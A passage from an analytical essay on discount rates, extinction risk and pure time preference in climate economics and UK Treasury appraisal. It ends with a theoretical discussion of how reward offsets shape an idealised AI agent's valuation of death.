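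The same change makes the total benefit finite in an example that Kenneth Arrow thought decisive. Suppose that the first generation can give up one unit to produce a small benefit α for every later generation, forever. Without discounting, the total benefit is infinite, however small α is, and the first generation should keep giving up more as long as it has anything left. With a hazard p per period, the expected benefit is α(1 − p)/p. If p is 0.1% and α is 0.01, that is about 10 units for each unit given up, which is still large enough to support Arrow's separate complaint that impartiality demands too much saving.

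None of this produces a ranking of streams that are certain to last forever. Chichilnisky and colleagues would answer that humanity cannot have such a future. Greaves reports a similar reply, that it would be perverse to base ethics for the actual world on paradoxes that arise only in very different ones. Other replies to the theorems, which she also reports, don't involve extinction. The economist Christian Gollier questions the need for a best stream, since a planner can often tell without one that a policy improves on the status quo. This doesn't help when the totals being compared have no defined value. Lars-Gunnar Svensson gives up the form of continuity that the theorems assume, and proves that a complete ranking can then treat all periods alike. A zero rate of pure time preference therefore doesn't depend on the certainty of extinction, although the formula for W does.

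Graciela Chichilnisky had herself raised a difficulty for discounted sums in 1996. If a discounted sum ranks one policy above another, there is always some date after which nothing that happens, however good or bad, can reverse the ranking. She called this a "dictatorship of the present", and extinction discounting has the same feature. At a hazard of 0.1% a year and with a constant population, everyone born more than 10,000 years from now together has less than 0.005% of the total weight. A defender can reply that humanity has only about a one-in-22,000 chance of lasting that long at such a hazard, so the small weight doesn't show neglect. In their joint paper, Chichilnisky and colleagues also describe a mixed criterion with an extra term for the very distant future. One could read that term as a chance that extinction never comes.

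### Certain extinction and a fixed hazard

The theorem assumes that the probability of survival eventually falls to zero. Chichilnisky and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing to background dangers such as the brightening of the sun. Their argument is strong for a species confined to one planet. If people had settled several star systems, the brightening of the sun would not kill them all, though the running-down of the universe might still kill everyone eventually.

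Even certain extinction is not enough, because the expected number of people must also be finite. If the chance of surviving t centuries were 1/(1 + t), extinction would be certain, but with a constant population the expected number of people would still be infinite. With a constant hazard, the expected number is finite only if the population grows more slowly than the chance of survival shrinks. At Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year, population growth of 0.2% a year forever would make the expected number infinite. At a natural hazard of one in 87,000 a year, growth of 0.002% a year forever would also make it infinite.

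Nobody expects exponential population growth to continue forever on Earth. A population spreading through space at a limited speed could grow roughly with the cube of time, and even a small constant hazard would eventually outweigh that growth. So the finite-population condition is reasonable as long as the hazard stays above some positive level. A steadily falling hazard, or any real chance of surviving forever, would put the condition in doubt.

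The other assumption, that policy doesn't affect the hazard, is a bigger problem for Stern's number. It restricts the theorem to background dangers, so the estimates of natural risk limit the discount rate to about 0.001% a year. The lower rate raises the weight modestly over a century, from 0.905 to about 0.999, but over a thousand years the weight rises from 0.37 to about 0.99.

A rate near 0.1% requires including nuclear war, engineered diseases and similar dangers, all of which governments can affect. Chichilnisky and colleagues say at the start of their paper that badly managed climate change could also bring extinction closer. If so, σₜ differs between the policies the Stern Review compared, and a single set of weights leaves out one of the benefits of cutting emissions. Their theorem therefore supports the Review's method but not the size of its rate, even though Stern co-wrote both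 the paper and the Review.

### Events other than extinction

Sidgwick's exception also covered uncertainty about what our actions will achieve, and Mintz-Woo extends the discount rate to part of this uncertainty. Economic models of climate policy leave out many possible events, some of which would make the policy irrelevant. Under his principle, a modeller may discount for such an event if the choice of policy affects neither the event's probability, which must come from outside the model, nor the value of what follows it.

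The reasoning takes one step. Suppose that an event of this kind will have happened by time t with probability q, and that the outcome at t is then worth X. If it hasn't happened, one policy gives a value of a at t and the other gives b. The expected values are

qX + (1 − q)a and qX + (1 − q)b

The expected values of the two policies differ by (1 − q)(a − b). X cancels, leaving the factor 1 − q applied to whatever the policies change. Because q can only rise with time, this factor looks like a time discount. Extinction is the standard example, and economists usually explain its effect by saying that utility afterwards is zero. According to Mintz-Woo, utility need not be zero, because any value works if it is the same under both policies. He considers this the main advantage of using a discount rate, because a modeller who listed every outcome separately would have to decide how bad extinction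 is.

His example is a discount rate for policies to cut emissions and adapt to climate change. For extinction he adopts Stern's 0.1% a year. He adds 0.01% for the roughly 1% chance that humanity will have left Earth for other planets by 2100, and another 0.01% for futures in which people stay but the climate no longer affects them, perhaps because they live under domes. The total is 0.12%, which gives utility a century away a weight of 0.887 instead of 0.905. Some surprises from outside the model add nothing to the rate. A plague might have nothing to do with the climate, but the harm it did would depend on how many people were alive, which earlier policies could have affected.

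Mintz-Woo offers these numbers tentatively, and some of his arithmetic needs correcting. The yearly rate for an event with probability q over t years is (1 − q)^(−1/t) − 1, so a 10% risk over a century gives 0.105%. His printed formula uses the probability that the event happens instead of the probability that it doesn't, which would give 2.3%. He also gives 0.42% a year as the rate for a 50% chance of extinction by 2100, but a constant hazard of that size implies about a 34% chance over a full century. A 50% chance over a century would need about 0.7% a year. Neither error affects the principle or the 0.12%.

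A more serious objection is that the rate now depends on the policy. Moving to other planets might make a sea wall worthless, but it would not do the same to research on vaccines or spacecraft. Mintz-Woo concedes in a note that his second and third figures would be very different for other policies or other models. Two projects that would give the same person the same benefit in the same year could then get different weights. That makes sense if the weights measure how likely each project is to succeed, but then they are no longer a general weight on utility at that date. His second condition also limits the extension. It requires the value after the event to be the same under all the policies being compared, so the more varied those policies are, the fewer events will qualify. A government choosing between two designs of sea wall can ignore the value after people move to other planets, because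 it is the same under both. If it is choosing between a sea wall and a space programme, it can't, and extinction is the only one of the three events that still qualifies.

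## The view that pure time preference counts as well

Many economists accept that a risk of extinction is a reason to discount but don't think it is the only one. They add a rate of pure time preference to the hazard, so they would still give later people's utility somewhat less weight if humanity were certain to survive. Spackman (2011), in *Government discounting controversies*, defends such a rate. He thinks that it has a respectable ethical basis, that most people would accept it, and that the arguments for a rate near zero are weak.

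### Arrow's weak argument

Kenneth Arrow's weak argument is that without pure time preference the present generation would have to save an implausible share of its income. That sacrifice is large but limited, whereas the sacrifice in his example of a small benefit to every later generation has no limit short of everything the present generation has.

Suppose a society lives off wealth of 2,000, which returns 5% a year whatever its size, so its first year's income is 100. A planner with ρ = 0 should save another unit whenever it will add more utility later than now. A saved unit grows at 5% a year, while the utility from an extra unit of consumption falls at rate θg as people get richer. On the best plan these two rates are equal, so with θ = 1.5 consumption must grow at 3.33% a year. Wealth must grow just as fast to support it, so the society must save 67 of its first year's income and consume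 the other 33.

If ρ is above zero and the return is i, the best plan satisfies i = ρ + θg, and the share of income saved is

s = g/i = (1/θ)(1 − ρ/i)

With ρ = 0 the saving rate is 1/θ, whatever the return. A society that saved only 20% would start with consumption of 80, and the patient society would take nearly 38 years to reach the same level of consumption as that society. After a century the patient society would consume more than 900 a year and the other society about 217. The early generations would live on a third of their income for the sake of people many times richer than themselves.

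Extinction discounting hardly reduces this burden, since the planner still saves 65% at Stern's hazard of 0.1% a year. Adding a modest pure time preference of 0.5% a year only lowers saving to 59%. Saving falls to 20% only if ρ is 3.5%, and at that rate a life a century from now counts for about 3% as much as one today. Few people who defend pure time preference want a rate that high.

There are several ways to reject the calculation without raising ρ. The economist Partha Dasgupta treats the implausible savings rate as evidence that θ should be higher. At θ = 3 the society saves a third of its income, and at θ = 5 it saves a fifth. This reply is a problem for anyone who wants strong climate policy, because in the Ramsey equation a higher θ also raises the discount rate when consumption is growing. With growth of 2% a year, θ = 3 gives a consumption discount rate of 6% even when ρ is zero,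 which is higher than Nordhaus's rate.

Spackman also reports an objection from Brad DeLong, Simon Dietz and others that much economic growth comes from better technology, not from saving. If later people will be richer anyway, a planner has less reason to save for them. The return on wealth also falls as a society accumulates more of it. In the standard growth model with both features, the long-run savings rate at ρ = 0 is 1/θ multiplied by the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If that share is a third and θ is 1.5, the society saves 22% of its income instead of 67%. A society that starts with little capital would save more than 22% until its economy settles down, so some of the burden on early generations remains.

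Derek Parfit gave a different answer in *Reasons and Persons*. If we think no generation has to make very large sacrifices, we can say so directly, as a limit on what morality requires, without claiming that later benefits matter less. A discount rate would be a poor substitute for such a limit because it also reduces the weight of later benefits that require very little sacrifice from the present generation.

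Raising θ doesn't answer Spackman's version of the argument, which concerns benefits that may be worth just as much to rich people as to poor ones, such as the survival of a species or the elimination of a disease. The θg term doesn't apply to these benefits. Suppose that a project would add one unit of utility every year for as long as humanity exists. At a hazard of 0.1% a year and no pure time preference, its expected benefit is 1,000 units, so people today should give up almost that much for it. Adding a pure time preference of 0.5% cuts the figure to about 167. Spackman says that a near-zero rate implies far greater sacrifices than societies now make, "rightly or wrongly". Someone who thinks societies sacrifice too little will not see this as an objection to a near-zero rate.

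### Partiality towards people close to us

Parents care more about their own children than about strangers, and few moral views condemn them for it. In 2007 the economists Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn used this kind of partiality to criticise the Stern Review, in a paper that Spackman quotes at length. They accept that equal weights might suit a government settling claims among its own citizens, but point out that governments do not weigh foreigners' interests in this way. They recommend taking seriously agent-relative ethics, in which the weight someone should give to another person's good depends partly on the relation between the two. They trace the idea back at least to Hume and think the public probably shares it universally. Arrow also appealed to agent-relative ethics to explain why a generation may favour itself.

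Tyler Cowen and Parfit reply that how close we are to people is different from when they live. Ties roughly weaken with distance in time, but they also weaken with distance in space, and nobody proposes to discount people's interests by the mile. Spackman answers that a rate per yard would be a bad tool. He says British people may care less about the Congolese than about the French, but more about New Zealanders. But his example supports Cowen and Parfit, because New Zealand is the farthest of the three. If concern depends on relationships rather than distance in space, it could also depend on relationships rather than distance in time.

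A constant discount rate poorly reflects the strength of personal ties. At 1% a year, a great-grandchild born 70 years from now counts half as much as a stranger born today. Someone born in 350 years counts only about 61% as much as someone born in 300, though nobody alive has a closer tie to one than to the other.

One kind of partiality produces a constant discount rate. Suppose each generation gives its children's prospects 80% of the weight it gives its own lives, and those prospects include the children's concern for their own children. Grandchildren then get 64% and great-grandchildren about 51%. With 30 years between generations, that is a discount rate of about 0.74% a year. But these weights apply only to a family's own descendants and depend on how many generations away they are, so they give the family no reason to give less weight to strangers born later.

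Even if the appeal to partiality succeeds, it doesn't support pure time preference in the strict sense, because the weight depends on a relationship, and two people born on the same day can have different weights. A government could still use the date as a rough proxy for that relationship. This would be easier to defend in decisions about how much to help later people than in decisions about harming them. A government may spend more on its own hospitals than on foreign ones, but few people think this entitles it to dump toxic waste abroad.

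### Market rates and public preferences

William Nordhaus takes his discount rate from markets. Spackman names him as one of very few economists who require the terms of the Ramsey equation to add up to a commercial rate of return. The rate of pure time preference, ρ, that a market return implies therefore depends on the value of θ. If the return is 5% and growth is 2%, then ρ = 5% − (θ × 2%), which is 3% if θ is 1, 1% if θ is 2, and zero if θ is 2.5.

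The implied ρ also depends on which market's returns are used. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, written for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the extra return on British shares over safe assets at about 5% a year. Inflation-protected government bonds yielded only about 2% in June 2026. Freeman and Groom recommend a growth rate of 1.5% and a θ of 1.25, so θg is 1.875%. Subtracting this from the safe return of 2% leaves a ρ of about 0.1%. They also think that people save as a precaution against economic disasters, which lowers safe returns by about 0.5 percentage points. Allowing for that raises the implied ρ to about 0.6%. Much of the gap between Nordhaus's rate and Stern's could therefore be a reward for risk.

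The best reason to care about market returns is that a government could invest the money instead. Stern's rate would justify spending £247,000 now to prevent £1 million of damage in a century. The same money invested at 5% would grow to about £37 million, which future people would presumably prefer to having the damage prevented. But a planner with no pure time preference would make this comparison too, because she wants to do as much good as she can with the money, so the comparison gives no reason to count later utility for less. It also assumes that someone will keep the fund intact for a hundred years and pay it to the people who suffer the damage.

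Critics of Nordhaus's approach say that market rates reflect what people do, not what they owe to others. Most savers are shifting consumption within their own lives, and people born in 2150 can't take part in today's markets. The usual reply appeals to democracy. In 1963 the economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government acts only on the preferences of its present members. The economists Raymond Kopp and Paul Portney complained in 1999 that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, had set those preferences aside. This is a serious argument about who should decide policy, but it has less bearing on what voters should decide, since a majority can be wrong about what it owes to people who have no vote.

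The public's preferences aren't clear either, and Spackman concedes that there seems to be no solid evidence of them. He cites surveys by Maureen Cropper and colleagues, published in 1994, in which respondents judged saving one person today equivalent to saving six in 25 years or 45 in a century. These answers imply discount rates of about 7.4% a year over 25 years and 3.9% over a century. In 2003 Shane Frederick showed that such answers depend heavily on how the interviewer words the question.

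Spackman complains that people who favour a near-zero rate either just assert it or miss the point, and that they don't apply such a rate to their own money. The first complaint is too strong, because Cowen had published his argument from the Pareto principle nearly two decades earlier. The second may well be true, but a judge can favour her children at home without having the right to favour them in court. Spackman would answer that governments, unlike judges, openly favour their own citizens.

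He also gives two practical reasons for a higher rate. Later societies may have values we would dislike, as Nordhaus had suggested, and civilisation may be much more likely to destroy itself than Stern assumed. Neither reason is a pure time preference, because someone who learned that a future society would survive and be admirable would have no reason on these grounds to discount its utility.

### The Treasury's formula

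The UK Treasury has long combined a risk of catastrophe with pure time preference in a single formula:

r = δ + L + μg

Here μ is the θ of the Ramsey equation. The formula splits ρ into a rate of pure time preference, δ, and an allowance for risk, L. In a policy paper of December 2025, HM Treasury describes δ as "the 'impatience' associated with having benefits 'now' rather than later" and L as covering unpredictable risks that an appraisal normally leaves out. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets δ at 0.5%, L at 1%, μ at 1 and g at 2%, which gives a discount rate of 3.5% over the first 30 years. For health the Treasury used 1.5%, which is δ + L, on the grounds that people don't value health less as they get richer. A year of healthy life 30 years away therefore counted about 64% as much as one now.

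The Treasury did not mean all of L to be a risk of extinction. A risk that large would imply about a 63% chance of extinction within a century. The Treasury's guidance gives natural disasters that disrupt a project as an example of the risks in L, and adds a small premium because most projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is doing well. According to Freeman and Groom, L also covered extinction, individual mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified amounts. Most of these don't belong in a survival probability. A flood that destroys a railway removes the railway's benefits, but the people who would have used it are still there and their utility counts. The Treasury's formula therefore separates pure time preference from risk but doesn't specify how much of the risk is a hazard of extinction.

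The meaning of the 0.5% for δ is equally uncertain. *A formula for success* (2020), an analysis by the economics consultancy Oxera, traces the figure to a survey of more than 200 experts about the long-term discount rate for society and its components. Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje conducted the survey and later published the results as *Discounting Disentangled* (2018).

| | Median | Mean | Most common answer |
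|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Social discount rate, excluding project risk | 2% | 2.27% | 2% |

More than three-quarters of the experts found an overall rate of 2% acceptable. They agreed much less about pure time preference, where a few very high answers pulled the mean to twice the median. Oxera points out that the survey didn't separate δ from L. An expert could have answered 0.5% while believing that pure time preference should be zero and 0.5% is a reasonable hazard. The Treasury may therefore have counted some of the same risk twice when it added L to the median answer. The same confusion might explain why the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could describe zero as the majority view among economists in 2014, as Oxera reports.

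Oxera calculates that even a rate of 0.5% halves the weight of people's welfare after 139 years. It also shows that a much lower overall rate, 2.45%, is defensible. The Treasury's formula gives that figure if δ is zero, L is 0.2%, μ is 1.5 and g is 1.5%. CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting* also calls for a δ of zero, because any higher rate favours present generations in a way that is hard to justify morally.

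Freeman and Groom disagreed. In June 2026 they recommended keeping δ at 0.5%, citing expert opinion and the best evidence available, although they admitted that good estimates of social preferences are scarce. They wanted to keep L at 1% too, but only as a premium for projects that pay off most when people are already prosperous. Analysts would allow for obsolescence when they forecast a project's benefits, and individual mortality would drop out of the discount rate altogether. A new term of −0.5% would represent the risk of economic disasters. With the lower growth rate and higher μ, the calculation is

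0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

After comparing this with bond yields, a survey and foreign practice, Freeman and Groom settled on 2%. Adding L gives 3%.

The disaster term is negative because a risk that later people will be very poor is a reason to save more for them. A risk of extinction has the opposite effect, since nobody would be left to use the savings. Freeman and Groom's formula includes pure time preference but no separate term for extinction, while the Stern Review did the reverse.

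They also propose to stop testing how results change when δ is zero. For projects that affect several generations, officials would publish the undiscounted benefits over time, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately. Beyond 125 years, a direct analysis of people's welfare would replace the discount rate. At 0.5% a year, pure time preference alone would give utility 125 years from now about 54% of the weight of utility today.

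On 28 October 2026, HM Treasury changed the approach to discounting in *The Green Book*, the government's guide to appraising public spending. University of York (2026) reports that the headline rate fell from 3.5% to 3%, and that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part. Freeman and Groom proposed the new rate, but because ministers did not accept every recommendation in full, the change in rate doesn't show that the Treasury also adopted their reading of L.

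### Does mortality explain personal impatience?

Anyone who bases δ on the public's preferences must assume that people have a pure time preference. If their own mortality explained all their impatience, their preferences would give society no reason for a positive δ, because a society can outlive its members.

Menahem Yaari, to whom Diamond credited his theorem, worked out how mortality affects a consumer in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). The consumer's discount rate on utility is ρ + λ(t), where ρ is her rate of pure time preference and λ(t) is her hazard of dying at time t. Even if ρ is zero, she becomes more impatient as she ages because λ(t) rises.

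Yaari also showed that insurance can cancel this effect. Suppose 1,000 people aged 80 each put £100 into a fund that earns 2%, and only those still alive after a year share the proceeds. If 5% of them die, 950 survivors share £102,000 and get about £107.37 each. The extra return exactly compensates each investor for the risk of dying before collecting. A person who can buy such an annuity at a fair price, and doesn't care what happens to her money after her death, will plan her spending as if she faced no risk of dying. In the Ramsey equation, her hazard raises the return and the discount rate by the same amount, so it cancels out.

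Most people don't hold all their savings in annuities, so mortality might still affect their choices, but adults' death rates are too low to affect those choices much until old age. The table below uses approximate British death rates for men and women combined. It shows how much money a year from now would be worth the same as £100 now to someone who discounts only because she may die, assuming her utility is proportional to the money.

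| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Amount in a year that matches £100 now |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06% | £100.06 |
| 50 | 0.3% | £100.30 |
| 70 | 1.6% | £101.63 |
| 80 | 5% | £105.26 |

In the meta-analysis by Matousek and colleagues, the average rate is about 33% a year after correcting for researchers' tendency to leave implausible results unpublished. At that rate, the amount would be £133. A person would have to be about 95 for her risk of dying to justify that rate. Mortality accounts for only about a hundredth of the measured rate at 50, and less than a fifth at 80. Many subjects in such experiments are students, whose risk of dying within a year is well under 0.1%.

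The rest of the 33% isn't necessarily pure time preference, because the subjects were usually choosing between sums of money. Suppose a subject who can borrow at 10% takes £100 now over £120 in a year. She could have chosen the £120, borrowed £100 to spend now, and repaid £110 a year later, leaving her £10 better off. She has no reason to turn that down, however impatient she is. Subjects who take the smaller sum may be unable to borrow, doubt that the experimenter will pay, or not think of the choice as an investment. None of these would justify giving less weight to the utility of people who live later.

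## The view that the risk should be modelled openly

Economists who accept pure time preference and those who reject it disagree about the size of ρ, but both use the discount rate to account for the risk that nobody will be there. A third view keeps this risk out of the discount rate and treats it, like the chance that a dam will fail, as a probability that an evaluator should record next to the outcomes it affects. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2017) defends a version of this view for climate policy in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?* He thinks governments should consider growth, risk and the limits of what we owe to later people, but argues that these have little to do with dates, so a weight that depends only on the date is a poor proxy for them.

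### Why a rate is a poor proxy

The philosopher Joseph Heath defends a positive rate of pure time preference in climate policy. He calls it "unproductive hair-splitting" to distinguish people who discount because time itself matters from people who discount because time correlates with something else that matters. Tarsney replies that anyone who uses time as a proxy has to show that it is a good one.

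If an analyst gives less weight to people who are not yet alive, a constant discount rate could roughly track the replacement of today's population over a few decades. After about a century, almost everyone now alive will have died, so the weight should stop falling, but a constant rate keeps lowering it. The analyst can instead look up how fast people alive today are expected to die and set the weights accordingly.

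Uncertainty about what a policy will achieve is no better a reason for a discount rate. Economists already allow for it elsewhere in their models, so Tarsney thinks a rate would count it twice. This uncertainty also does not always grow with time. Even drastic cuts in emissions would probably change little within 50 years, while modest cuts would probably prevent substantial harm 150 years from now. A discount rate meant to represent uncertainty would therefore give more weight to the earlier benefit, even though it is less certain.

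Tarsney also considers discounting as a way to limit sacrifice. In the example, a clerical error sends a man to Hell instead of Limbo, where he would have been mildly content forever. As compensation, Satan offers him a day in Heaven on his way to Limbo, and the number of days in Heaven doubles for each day he stays in Hell first. Waiting another day always increases his total utility, so if he maximises utility he never leaves. He would leave if he discounted the future at 51% a day, because two days in Heaven tomorrow would count for slightly less than one today. But Satan can then offer him one day in Heaven immediately, followed by eternity in Hell. At 51% a day, that eternity counts for only 0.96 of a day, so the offer has a small positive value. If a day in Limbo is worth a hundredth of a day in Heaven, the man prefers the offer to Limbo.

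Now suppose the 51% is a hazard, so that each day the man has a 51% chance of ceasing to exist. Taking the second offer is then sensible, because he can expect to spend less than a day in Hell. The weights are the same as before, but now they describe what is likely to happen to him. Someone who knew only the rate couldn't tell whether the man was making a terrible mistake.

Tarsney has "no great quarrel" with a discount rate for catastrophic risks if policy can't affect the risk and the risk is roughly constant, but he thinks very few risks meet both conditions. The risk of asteroid impacts, the usual example, depends partly on policy because a richer and more advanced society is better able to prevent them. Nearby supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are beyond our control, but they are so unlikely in any given year that they would justify only a negligible rate.

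Tarsney would replace the single discounted total with a short list of costs, with separate entries for ordinary consumption, environmental goods that nothing can replace, disease and displacement among the poorest, loss of life, and the risk of a global catastrophe. People would debate directly, as a separate question, how much we must sacrifice for the future. A government would still have to decide how much consumption to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe. Tarsney allows that there may be a correct overall ranking of policies, and expects people to get closer to it if they can see what they are comparing.

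### What the ending is worth

An open model needs more than a survival probability, because the ending has a value too. Suppose an agent receives r_t in each period while it lasts, and each period after its ending is worth b. For a person who values only her own experiences, b is probably zero. For a society that might collapse into permanent poverty, b is the value of a period of that poverty. Over H periods, the expected total is

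Σ [S(t) r_t + (1 − S(t)) b] = Hb + Σ S(t)(r_t − b)

The term Hb is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The rest of the total is a sum of survival weights multiplied by r_t − b, the difference in value between lasting through a period and having ended before it. If r_t is below b in every period, each further period lowers the total, and the agent is better off if the end comes sooner.

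Suppose an agent receives 4 units in every period. It lasts 100 periods on average, counting the first, if the hazard is a constant 1% per period, and 50 if it is 2%. The table gives the expected value of the agent's existence at each hazard, compared with having ended at the start.

| Value of each period after the ending (b) | Hazard of 1% | Hazard of 2% | Better hazard for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
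| −6 | 1,000 | 500 | 1% |
| 0 | 400 | 200 | 1% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | neither |
| 5 | −100 | −50 | 2% |

With a fixed hazard, b doesn't affect choices between streams of reward, so it is easy to forget. But it matters when the options differ in how long the agent is likely to survive. An immortal agent with a γ of 0.99 has nothing that corresponds to b, so its discount rate can't show whether survival is worth having.

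Some climate economists include the value of the ending directly. In *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2014) study an irreversible collapse, either extinction or a permanent fall to subsistence, after which people's welfare no longer depends on what earlier generations did. They set the utility of life after the collapse at zero and measure all other utility relative to that level, which is equivalent to using r_t − b.

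How bad extinction would be depends partly on whether it is a loss that future people never exist. Mejean, Pottier and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity*, built a climate model with an explicit risk of extinction and compared policies under ethical rules that differ in how much they value a larger population. Paris School of Economics' *How ethical choices shape policies in the context of climate risks?* describes a model of this kind with three scenarios: rising emissions, warming limited to 3°C and warming limited to 2°C. A strong preference for a larger population always led to more ambitious policy. When that preference was strongest, the 2°C limit was almost always best, even if the risk of catastrophe was low. An economist who represented extinction only by adding 0.1% to the discount rate would leave out the judgement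 about how much a larger population matters.

### An agent for which death is worth zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show what can happen when nobody chooses b. They study AIXI, a theoretical model of a generally intelligent agent that no computer could run exactly, and a simpler version that already knows how its environment works. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward. Its model assigns a probability to each observation and reward it might receive next, but these probabilities may add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.99, there is a 1% chance that the agent receives nothing. It can't act again without new input, so Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 1% as its chance of dying.

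They compare this environment with a second one, in which the missing probability is the chance of entering a death state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero. Any policy has the same value in both environments, because the second only adds outcomes with a reward of zero. The death state is like the absorbing state used to interpret a discount factor as a chance of ending, except that the chance may depend on everything the agent has done and observed. The agent therefore treats death as worth zero even if its model does not represent death.

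Two theorems about the agent that knows its environment follow from this. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of zero. If rewards are never negative and at least one other action has a positive value, the agent avoids the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, every action that keeps the agent alive has a negative value, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

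Subtracting 1 from every reward turns the first agent into the second by moving the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Martin and colleagues point out that in most reinforcement learning problems, such a shift changes none of the agent's choices. Here it does change them, because the value of death stays at zero. An agent that earned 0.3 at each step preferred to live, but after the shift it earns −0.7 for the same actions and prefers to die. The shift has the same effect as leaving the rewards alone and raising b from 0 to 1, the highest possible reward, which makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

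The problem disappears if the designer adds an explicit death state, chooses its reward and shifts that reward along with the others. Martin and colleagues also tentatively suggest that designers could exploit the effect. An agent that wanted to die might destroy itself once it was capable enough, instead of making itself more intelligent. They admit that such an agent would be dangerous too, and that agents that computers can run may behave differently. Both theorems concern certain death, so an agent with positive rewards might still accept a small risk of dying for a large enough reward.

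### Goals that outlast the agent

These agents value only the rewards they receive. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) makes the same assumption about people, comparing models in which they don't care about consumption after their death. But a woman who plants oaks at 80 presumably cares about something that will happen after she dies. An agent may similarly value states of the world whether or not it still exists when they occur.

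Let x_t be the value of the world at time t if the agent is still there, and y_t its value if the agent has ended. The expected value is

S(t)x_t + (1 − S(t))y_t

Suppose that an action today would improve the world at time t by d. If the improvement comes only while the agent exists, it raises x_t and leaves y_t alone, and its expected value is S(t)d. That is survival discounting. If the improvement comes either way, it raises both x_t and y_t, and its expected value is

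S(t)d + (1 − S(t))d = d

The survival probability cancels out. The agent can act only while it survives, but this gives it no reason to discount outcomes that don't depend on its survival.

In the earlier choice between 100 units now and 150 in 30 periods, at a hazard of 2% per period, an agent that had to survive to receive the later reward valued it at about 82 and took the 100. A woman facing the same hazard might instead choose between giving a village 100 units of benefit now and planting an orchard that will give it 150 units in 30 periods. If the orchard needs no further care, she should plant it, however high her hazard is. If it needs tending for the first five periods and only she can do it, she has about a 90% chance of finishing the job. The orchard is then worth about 136, and she should still plant it. Its value drops to 82 only if she has to tend it until the thirtieth period.

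So the right weight depends on how long she is needed and whether anyone else would take over, not on when the benefit arrives. If the orchard needs care for all 30 periods but there is an 80% chance that a neighbour would continue after her death, its chance of success is 0.545 + 0.455 × 0.8, or about 91%, and its value is again about 136.

A hazard still gives her a reason to hurry. If she could plant the same orchard today or ten periods from now, she should plant it today, because she has an 18% chance of dying before the later date. An observer might take this for impatience, though she may be hurrying to secure a benefit decades away.

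Discounting for the risk of human extinction suits a policy whose benefits all go to people, because human welfare ends if humanity does, but it doesn't suit effects on wild animals that would outlive us. If buried waste will poison animals in a thousand years whether or not people are still around, the risk of human extinction is no reason to discount the harm. Yet a hazard of 0.1% a year, applied to every effect of the policy, would reduce the weight given to that harm to 0.37.

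### Risk over a whole life

A hazard rate also leaves out the agent's attitude to risk over its whole life. Bommier (2006) argued in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* that the usual survival weights assume risk neutrality about length of life. They imply that someone with constant utility and no pure time preference would be indifferent between 40 more years for certain and a coin toss between 80 years and immediate death, though many people would choose the certain 40 years.

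Bommier calls the relevant attitude temporal risk aversion and illustrates it with two gambles over two periods. In the first, a coin toss decides whether someone has a good period followed by a bad one, or the reverse. In the second, it decides whether both periods are good or both are bad. Each period has a 50% chance of being good in both gambles, so a person who is neutral about risk to her lifetime total is indifferent between them. A temporally risk-averse person prefers the first gamble because it guarantees her one good period. The risk of death is more like the second gamble, since dying early takes away every later period at once. She can partly insure herself by consuming more while she is young, so that if she dies early, she will not have spent her life saving.

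This attitude can make an agent discount faster than its hazard without any pure time preference. Suppose its total utility is U and it values a whole life at

1 − e^(−kU)

where k measures its aversion to risk over the total. The agent receives utility at a constant rate of 1 until it dies at a random time T, with a constant hazard λ. Its total is therefore U = T.

Now add a small amount of utility, ε, at time t. An agent that dies before t gains nothing. If it dies later, at T, its total rises by ε and the value of its life rises by about kεe^(−kT). The gain is smaller for a longer life, which was already worth more. Averaging over all the times of death after t, each with probability density λe^(−λT), gives an expected gain of

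∫ₜ^∞ λe^(−λT) · kεe^(−kT) dT = [kελ/(λ + k)] · e^(−(λ + k)t)

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on t. Utility at time t therefore has the weight e^(−(λ + k)t) relative to the same amount of utility now, and the discount rate is λ + k. If λ is 1% and k is 2%, the agent discounts at 3%.

At t = 30 the weight is 0.407, although the agent has a 74.1% chance of surviving that long. The remaining factor, 0.549, reflects its attitude to risk. Extra utility at t = 30 goes only to lives that have already lasted 30 periods, while extra utility now also improves the short lives, where it does more good. Yet the agent has no bias towards early dates. If it knew when it would die, it wouldn't care when in its life a unit of utility came, because the total would be the same.

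If the agent receives utility at a rate u instead of 1, its discount rate is λ + ku. Doubling u from 1 to 2 raises the discount rate from 3% to 5%, because an early death now loses the agent more utility. Since u is measured relative to the ending, it equals r − b, where r is the utility rate before the ending and b is the rate after it. The value of the ending therefore affects a risk-averse agent's impatience even when the hazard is fixed. If r is 1 and b rises from 0 to 0.5, the discount rate falls from 3% to 2%.

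### The same rate from different preferences

An agent that discounts at 3% under a 1% hazard might have either a pure time preference of 2% or a k of 2%. Bommier proves a more general result for people who face a fixed pattern of mortality with a positive hazard at every age. A model with risk aversion and no pure time preference can match, arbitrarily closely, any behaviour that survival weights and a non-negative pure time preference can explain.

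A tester can separate the two explanations by changing the hazard, but not every change works. A permanent rise from 1% to 2% moves both agents' discount rates from 3% to 4%, assuming that they receive utility at the same constant rate as before. During a very brief doubling of the hazard, the agent with pure time preference discounts at 4% and the risk-averse agent at 6%. The tester can also tell the agents when they will die. With death before that date ruled out, the agent with pure time preference still discounts at 2% and the risk-averse agent doesn't discount at all.

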